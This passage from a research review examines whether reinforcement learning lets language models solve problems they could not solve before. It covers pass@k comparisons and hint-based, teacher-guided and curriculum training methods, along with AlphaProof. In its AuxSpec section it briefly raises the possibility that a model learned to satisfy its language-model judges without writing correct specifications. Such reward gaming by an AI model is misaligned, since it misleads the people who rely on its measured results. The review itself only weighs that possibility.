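| 4 whose starting model often ran out of tokens | +7.8 points | +0.2 points |
| 16 others | +0.2 points | +3.2 points |
| All 20 | +1.7 points | +2.6 points |

The average net reach on the same problems was 0.3 points. Yang also checked 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem, and confirmed only five. In most of the others, the starting model solved the problem when it had more attempts, or the two answers differed only in form.

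With only eight attempts, this definition of reach should count too many problems as new, which makes the low figures more convincing. But Yang's treatment of unfinished attempts lowers reach. If the starting model never solved a problem but left any attempt unfinished, Yang counts the gain as finishing or reliability. Such problems account for a tenth to a third of the gain, and with 64,000 tokens the starting models solved fewer than half of the ones that the trained models got right. Counting these problems as unsolved would leave net reach below two points for most models but raise it to 6.7 points for ProRL v2, a later version of ProRL that trained for 3,000 steps.

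The evidence on ProRL v2 is therefore mixed. At its training limit of 8,000 tokens, its whole gain on physics under the main definition came from finishing more of its answers. But ProRL v2 also produced two of the five confirmed new solutions. Across 16 models, the number of training steps was almost unrelated to reach. Two models trained with hints had the highest net reach on a harder set of physics problems, though their gains were small.

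### The 29 newly solved GSM8K problems

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) found 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. They sampled 64 solutions for each problem from the starting model.

| Attempts by the starting model | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 29 problems solved | 23.5% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

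The starting model could already solve all 29 problems, so none was newly solvable. But this is weak evidence for the sharpening view, because a problem counted as "wrong" if the model failed it in a single attempt, always choosing the most probable token. With ordinary sampling, the model solved these problems in almost a quarter of its attempts.

The same study suggests that some measured gains come from better formatting rather than better mathematics. Du and colleagues looked for features in a related 1.5-billion-parameter model. Features are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable properties of the text. Training mostly strengthened features for formatting, such as step breaks and answer markers. When the team artificially strengthened these features in the starting model, its accuracy under strict formatting rules rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% after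 reinforcement learning. Accuracy that ignored formatting changed only modestly, but it rose from 30.0% to 40.8% in a longer training run of 2,000 further steps, so sustained training also improved the model's ability to reach correct answers.

### Cases where the starting model did not catch up

The clearest recent exception concerns program specifications, which are precise statements of what a program must do. *AuxSpec* (Wang, Yuan et al., 2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write specifications in Lean, first by fine-tuning it on examples and then with reinforcement learning. On 300 test problems, the final model solved 88.2% within eight attempts, while the fine-tuned model solved 85.7% within 256. When both had 256 attempts, the final model solved 33 problems that the fine-tuned model did not, and missed only one that the fine-tuned model solved. Chance would make these two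 counts similar, so it cannot explain the result.

The result may not carry over to mathematics. The training gave partial credit for passing some of the checks, so the model could learn even from groups in which every attempt failed. These made up 37% of the groups for specifications, and in 88% of them partial credit provided a usable difference between attempts. The model also practised repairing its failed attempts with feedback. The experiment therefore supports the idea that informative rewards can extend a model's range, but it doesn't show that answer checks alone can.

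The scoring also relied partly on the language-model judges used in the training reward, so the model could have learned to satisfy them without writing correct specifications. Experts confirmed 90 of 100 accepted specifications. The final model also improved greatly on Verina, an independent test that compares specifications with reference versions, so errors by the judges are unlikely to explain the whole gain.

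*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports another exception, on artificial problems with five levels of difficulty. On the hardest, the starting model practically never produced a complete solution in up to 1,024 attempts, while the model trained with reinforcement learning solved them reliably within 16. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct solutions improved it faster than reinforcement learning at first, but the gains then levelled off. The hardest problems were those where a solution built only from elementary steps hardly fits within the token limit, so a higher limit might have helped the starting model. Even so, a solution short enough to fit would combine steps in a new way, which some researchers count as a new strategy.

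Evidence based on fewer attempts is less informative. *KARL* (2026) trained a model for tasks that require searching for information. Of the training tasks that the starting model had failed in all 16 attempts, 37.2% became at least partly solvable. But 16 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 17%, so the starting model might have solved many of these tasks with more attempts.

### What small models and old tests can show

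Most of this research uses models with at most 32 billion parameters because, as Wen and colleagues note, larger experiments are expensive. The training runs are also small. The longest GRPO run by Yue and colleagues used about 460,000 sampled solutions, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained with about 5.3 million and started from a model some 20 to 100 times larger than those in the mathematics comparisons. A rare strategy has more chances to appear in a larger run, and a stronger starting model may find useful steps that a small one never samples.

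Model size may affect reach, but the evidence is unclear. In Yang's study, four of the five models with at least 7 billion parameters had higher net reach on physics than any smaller model. But checking the answers more leniently reduced the largest model's net reach from 1.3 points to 0.4. Yang leaves open whether real reach grows with model size.

Older tests also have few unsolved problems left on which training could show a gain. Qwen2.5-7B already solved 96.2% of the 500 MATH problems within 256 attempts, so only 19 remained. On AIME 2024, only seven were unsolved. A starting model may also have seen old problems or their solutions during pre-training. Its rare successes could then be partly recall, and the test would understate what training adds on unfamiliar problems.

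The published comparisons are therefore good evidence that common training methods mostly make small open models more reliable at problems they could already sometimes solve. They don't show that the same limit applies to frontier training, which uses larger models, more samples and often richer feedback. A direct test at larger scale is possible because DeepSeek has published the weights of both R1-Zero and its starting model. Giving each model 1,024 attempts at each of 30 new problems would mean generating about 61,000 solutions.

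### A measurement that could settle the dispute

A convincing test would use problems written after the starting model's training data ended, with proofs or programs that a computer can check, so that neither model could succeed by recall or guessing. Evaluators would raise the token limit until extra tokens no longer changed either model's score. They would use one set of samples to choose the problems each model fails and a fresh set to measure success on them. They would report gains and losses separately, because a net figure can hide both.

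Pass@k would not show whether a solution was new or merely rare. To find out, evaluators could cut the trained model's successful solutions just before each important step and have the starting model continue from there many times. A person or a program would then check how often the starting model took the same step.

If the starting model took each step about once in a thousand continuations, as in the earlier example of a four-step proof, training would have made a practically unreachable combination of steps reachable, but each step would already have been within the model's range. If the starting model never took one of the steps in 100,000 continuations, we could be 95% confident that the step's probability was below about 0.003%. That would be much stronger evidence of a new step than any pass@k curve, especially if the trained model took the step regularly and the result held across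 several training runs.

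## What helps on problems the model never solves?

A model learns nothing about a problem from training with answer checks if all its attempts fail. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, found that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved fewer than half of the problems in one common training set, even with 32 attempts at each. Researchers have tried to get a first success on such problems by making the model's attempts more varied or by giving it outside information, such as part of a solution, a teacher's solution or the correct answer.

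### More variety without outside help

Qu and colleagues collected problems that the Qwen3 model had failed in all of 128 long attempts, then tried three general remedies. The first was an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading probability over more next tokens. The second loosened GRPO's clipping so that a rare success could change the model more. The third rewarded pass@k instead of single attempts. No remedy made more problems solvable than ordinary training did. The first two made the model's choice of tokens increasingly random, and the third did worse as k increased. Rewarding pass@k can preserve several ways of solving a problem that the model sometimes solves, but it gives no reward when every attempt fails.

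Adding easier problems to the training set also hurt performance on the hard ones. After training on 256 hard problems alone, the model solved 32.9% of them within 16 attempts. This fell to 23.8% when the team added 256 problems that the model already solved about 30% of the time. Qu and colleagues attribute the drop to "ray interference", in which on-policy training improves the model fastest on problems where it already earns rewards, at the expense of other problems. In an experiment with two problems, the model learned the hard one much more slowly when an unrelated easy one was added.

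Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) found a similar effect in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*. They counted the training questions that a model solved at least once during reinforcement learning, and compared this with the number that the starting model solved in equally many attempts. The model in training solved more at first but eventually fell behind. As it settled on fewer answers to the solved questions, it also gave fewer different answers to the unsolved ones. If questions had no influence on each other, it would have kept answering the unsolved ones as the starting model does.

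Their remedy is an exploration bonus based on the final answer. XPO's bonus applies to whole responses, which are far too numerous to count. Final answers are easier to count, since the starting models gave fewer than 50 different ones per question on average. If the model has given answer $a$ to question $x$ a total of $N(x,a)$ times, the bonus is

$$b(x,a)=\min\left\{1,\ \sqrt{\frac{1}{N(x,a)}}\right\}$$

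An answer that has come up four times gets a bonus of 0.5, and one that has come up 100 times gets 0.1. With this bonus, the models solved more training questions, but their test scores did not improve consistently. Song and colleagues suspect that the bonus encourages the models to repeat wrong answers too often, since one check is enough to show that an answer is wrong.

A second version therefore subtracts a constant, such as 0.5, from the bonus. Suppose that all eight attempts at a question fail, six with an answer that has come up 100 times and two with an answer that has come up twice. GRPO's advantages would all be zero, but this version gives each of the six attempts −0.4 and each of the other two +0.21. Training can then make a common wrong answer less likely before the model has solved the question even once.

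In tests with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B, this version did better on average than GRPO over three training runs, at nearly every number of attempts from one to 32. But a new answer is only a rough sign of new reasoning, because an arithmetic error can also produce a new answer. The bonus also cannot favour strategy C over strategy B in the running example, since both lead to the same correct answer.

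### Starting partway through a solution

Qu and colleagues had more success with hints. Their method, Privileged On-Policy Exploration (POPE), has three steps:

1. For each hard problem, the team takes a solution written by a person and finds the shortest opening from which the model succeeds at least once.
2. The model trains on equal numbers of problems with and without this opening. The prompt tells it to study the partial solution and continue from there.
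3. The answer check rewards the model's own continuation. Training never asks the model to imitate the text of the hint.

The ten-step example shows why this can work. Without a hint, the model completes the solution about once in 170,000 attempts. With the first five steps as a hint, it succeeds about once in 410 attempts. Once training has made the last five steps reliable, an attempt without the hint only has to get the first five right, which also happens about once in 410 attempts. Training can then continue without the hint.

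Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove in *QuestA* that a good hint reduces the number of samples needed to roughly the square root of the number needed without it, assuming the model could have written the hint itself with reasonable probability. If the hint contains a step that the model would take only one time in a million, the model may learn to continue from that step without ever learning to take it.

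Qu and colleagues argue that a model can also learn from the content of a hint, because reasoning models often restate and reconsider earlier steps in their own words. When such an attempt succeeds, training reinforces the restated steps too. To test this, they told the model to continue without repeating or paraphrasing the hint. It then solved more problems with hints but fewer without them, which fits their explanation. On one problem they examined closely, the normally trained model reused several of the hint's ideas when working without it.

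The next table shows success rates without hints. HMMT is the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament.

| Training | Hard problems, one attempt | Hard problems, 16 attempts | HMMT 2025, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.6% | 7.4% | 29.1% |
| Reinforcement learning on hard problems | 13.6% | 32.9% | 31.0% |
| The same with hints (POPE) | 15.5% | 42.5% | 37.8% |
| Fine-tuning on complete human solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 24.5% |
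| Reinforcement learning on hard problems and 1,000 easy ones | 2.2% | 25.1% | 37.0% |
| The same with hints | 14.0% | 36.4% | 40.5% |

The benefit of hints persisted after the team removed them, and it carried over to new problems. Hints also prevented most of the damage from adding easy problems. But the hard problems in the table are the ones the models trained on, so HMMT is the better test of general ability.

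The starting model could also solve some of these problems. It had failed each of them 128 times when the team selected them, but it solved 7.4% of them within 16 new attempts. A model with a 0.5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 53% chance of failing all 128 attempts. This helps to explain how the model could learn so much without hints.

Li and colleagues took their hints from solutions by DeepSeek-R1. They trained Nemotron, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, for 100 steps with the first half of each solution as a hint, and then for another 1,900 steps with the first quarter. The longer hints made the problems much easier. Of about 26,000 problems, the model failed all eight attempts on 3,812 without a hint, on 3,155 with a quarter of the solution and on 143 with half of it.

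After training with hints, QuestA's model averaged 63.3% on five mathematics tests without hints, up from 53.1% before training. The same training without hints reached 60.4% and took almost twice as many steps to match the hinted model's intermediate score of about 61%. Practice on hard problems without hints therefore produced nearly three quarters of the gain in both POPE and QuestA. This was 25.5 of POPE's 35.1 points on hard problems within 16 attempts, and 7.3 of QuestA's 10.1 points.

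On the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams, the number of problems that the model failed to solve within 32 attempts fell from 11 to five, and it still solved every problem it had solved before. However, a model that fails a problem 32 times could still have a success rate of up to 9% on it, so the model may already have been able to solve the six newly solved problems. In Yang's harder physics test, QuestA and KnowRL had the highest net reach of the models trained with hints, though it was still small.

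### Mixing in a teacher's solution

A hint leaves the model to finish the solution, but training can also include a complete solution from a stronger model. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes LUFFY, a method in which each group of eight solutions contains one by DeepSeek-R1 and seven by the student model. A solution's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, as in GRPO, but without dividing by the standard deviation.

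If all seven of the student's solutions fail, the teacher's solution has an advantage of +0.875 and each of the student's has −0.125, so the group becomes useful for training. The teacher's solution has less influence as the student improves. If six of the student's seven solutions succeed, for example, the teacher's advantage is only +0.125.

Text that the student did not write is difficult to weight. GRPO multiplies each token's contribution by the ratio of its current probability to its probability under the model that produced it. Yan and colleagues set the teacher's probabilities to 1, partly because the two models may divide text into tokens differently. A teacher's token is then weighted by its probability $p$ under the student, so training mostly reinforces what the student would have written anyway. In their experiments, this version improved quickly at first, but its entropy collapsed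 and its final performance matched that of ordinary on-policy training.

LUFFY corrects this by replacing $p$ in the objective with

$$f(p)=\frac{p}{p+0.1}$$

The weight in the update, which multiplies the gradient of $\log p$, changes from $p$ to

$$\frac{0.1\,p}{(p+0.1)^2}$$

| Student's probability for the teacher's token | Weight before the correction | Weight after it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.09 |
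| 50% | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

The correction shifts weight from familiar tokens to uncommon ones. But it raises a weight at most tenfold, while ordinary fine-tuning gives every token a weight of 1. If strategy C began with a token that the student writes once in 10,000 attempts, a single LUFFY update would give that token about a thousandth of the weight that fine-tuning would. LUFFY is therefore better suited to steps the student takes occasionally than to steps it practically never takes.

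Yan and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with no teacher's help at test time.

| Training | Average on six mathematics tests | Average on three general tests |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy reinforcement learning | 45.5% | 57.3% |
| Fine-tuning on teacher solutions | 44.1% | 47.5% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 48.2% | 44.8% |
| LUFFY | 50.1% | 57.8% |

LUFFY did best in mathematics and avoided the damage to general ability that came with fine-tuning. A more direct test of the first-success problem trained Llama-3.1-8B on hard problems. With on-policy training, the reward collapsed to zero because the model hardly ever succeeded, whereas with LUFFY it rose steadily. A teacher's solutions can therefore start learning when a model's own samples do not. The experiment measured rewards during training, so it doesn't show how many previously unsolved problems the model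 could later solve alone.

LUFFY may also depend on the kind of solution it trains on. Qu and colleagues could not get it to train stably on solutions written by people. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), which also studies training from partial solutions, did run LUFFY for comparison and chose the same constant, 0.1, after trying three values. People's solutions are usually much terser than R1's and leave out the checking and backtracking that reasoning models write down. This may also explain why fine-tuning on people's solutions did so much harm in the POPE experiment.

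### Explaining a known answer

Many hard problems come with an answer but no good worked solution. *ExPO* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows the model the problem and the correct answer and asks it to write an explanation. It then trains the model to produce this explanation from the problem alone.

Bayes' rule shows what this could achieve at best. If $c$ is the reasoning and $a^*$ the correct answer, a model that used the answer perfectly would write explanations with probability

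$$\pi(c\mid x,a^*)=\frac{\pi(c\mid x)\,\pi(a^*\mid x,c)}{\pi(a^*\mid x)}$$

This is the distribution of the model's own successful attempts. A model that normally solves a problem once in 170,000 attempts would solve it every time. But it would still mostly use common strategies. In the running example, 99.9% of the explanations would use B, and C's share would rise only from 0.01% to 0.07%.

Real models are far from this ideal, because knowing the answer doesn't reveal how to derive it. A model can write something plausible and then state the number it was shown. Still, Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o, acting as a judge, credited these explanations with more correct steps than the model's ordinary attempts. They argue that the explanations are good training data because they are more likely to lead to the answer than the model's failed attempts, and closer to the model's usual writing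 than an expert's solution is.

The team combined this idea with both DPO and GRPO. In the DPO version, the explanation is the preferred response and an ordinary attempt is the dispreferred one. Fresh data again helped: having the model write new explanations during training, rather than only once at the start, raised pass@4 on MATH from 45.7% to 50.2% for a Llama model and from 54.3% to 60.4% for a Qwen model. The model's own explanations worked better than expert solutions in three of the four comparisons on MATH, by seven to 11 points. In the fourth, which used the Llama model with data renewed during training, expert solutions led by 3.4 points.

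The GRPO version adds a term that raises the probability of the explanation, so the model can learn from a problem even when all its attempts fail. MATH grades its problems from level 1 (easiest) to level 5. The table shows the share of test problems that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solved without access to the answers.

| Training | Attempts | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 128 | 80% | 42% | 9% |
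| GRPO | 4 | 77% | 39% | 2% |
| GRPO with fine-tuning on expert solutions | 4 | 83% | 65% | 12% |
| GRPO with self-explanations | 4 | 86% | 76% | 23% |

At level 5, the model trained on explanations solved more than twice as many problems with four attempts at each as the starting model did with 128. Taken at face value, this is one of the largest reported gains in the range of problems a model can solve.

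The starting model's scores look suspiciously low, however. Yue and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model from the same family, solved 96% of 500 MATH problems within 256 attempts. About a quarter of those problems are level 5, so the 7B model must have solved most of them. The size difference seems too small to explain a score of 9%. A short token limit or a strict answer format could have hidden the 3-billion-parameter model's ability. In that case, part of the gain would come from finishing or formatting solutions correctly.

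### Choosing problems just out of reach

A curriculum is a planned order of training problems. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, use one to spend a teacher's help where the model needs it most. They repeat three stages in each of three rounds:

1. The current model makes up to 256 attempts at each training problem, three times over. The average position of its first success measures how difficult the problem is for this model.
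2. A teacher writes detailed solutions to only 20 problems. Ten are problems that the model first solves after slightly more than 32 attempts, and ten are just beyond the limit of 256. The model then fine-tunes on these solutions.
3. GRPO trains the model on a wider range of problems. The range includes some that it can already solve, so that enough groups contain a success.

Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the curriculum raised average pass@256 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and 500 MATH problems by 9.8 points, while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5. The starting models had failed all 256 attempts on 538 problems, counting each model separately. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these at least once but no longer solved 38 others, which left 350 unsolved. Gains outnumbered losses by almost six to one, so chance cannot explain the result.

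One of these counts is questionable. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Cai and colleagues report 86 unsolved problems before training, but their own pass@256 scores imply 53. Excluding this model still leaves 173 gains and 33 losses.

More seriously, the tests seem to have understated what the starting models could do. In this study, Qwen3-8B solved only 23% of AIME 2024 problems within 256 attempts. Li and colleagues, citing the developers' documentation, list the same model at 76% in a single attempt. The two evaluations must have used very different settings, perhaps with and without long reasoning. The model could probably have solved many of the "unsolved" problems under better settings, and training may partly have taught it to reason well under the ones used here.

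The ordinary run also lacked both the teacher's solutions and the problem selection, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more. The sixty solutions are far less data than ordinary distillation uses, but they could still have taught the models a more effective style of reasoning.

### Searching with a proof checker

The methods with the clearest gains all rely on a known solution or answer. A proof checker, however, can confirm a proof that nobody has found before. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that combines such a checker with reinforcement learning.

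AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean. A neural network suggests next steps and estimates how promising each unfinished proof is, and a tree search explores the suggestions. Lean rejects invalid steps and reports what remains to be proved. When the search finds a complete proof, the network trains on it, which improves its suggestions in later searches. The system trained on millions of problems that another model had translated from ordinary language into Lean. A faulty translation can still be useful for training, because it usually yields another statement to prove or disprove.

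For the hardest problems, AlphaProof continues to train on the target problem. A language model writes a very large number of variants, such as special cases and simplified or more general versions. The system tries to prove these along with the original, and each success improves the network searching for the original proof. Variants help in much the same way as hints. If a variant needs only five of the ten steps in the earlier example, a model can solve it about once in 410 attempts, and practice on it makes those steps more reliable. Unlike a hint, a variant doesn't require anyone to know the solution. Because the variants come from the target problem, they should also be less prone to the interference that unrelated easy problems caused in the POPE experiments.

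At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest problem of the competition. It needed days of computation, and people translated the problems into Lean beforehand. Lean checked every step, so a lucky answer could not have earned credit. This is good evidence that search and learning together can solve very difficult problems without a reference solution. It is weaker evidence about training alone, because the method included a long search at test time.

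Problems that nobody has solved would be a more demanding test, since there is no solution to use as a hint or recall from the training data, unless specialists have overlooked one in the literature. If the model produced a formal proof, mathematicians would still have to confirm that the Lean statement expresses the intended theorem and that the result is new. Even a new theorem could come from an unusual combination of familiar steps, which the model might have found before reinforcement learning with enough attempts. To measure what that training added, a team would have to test the model from before reinforcement learning on the same problems, with the same amount of search.
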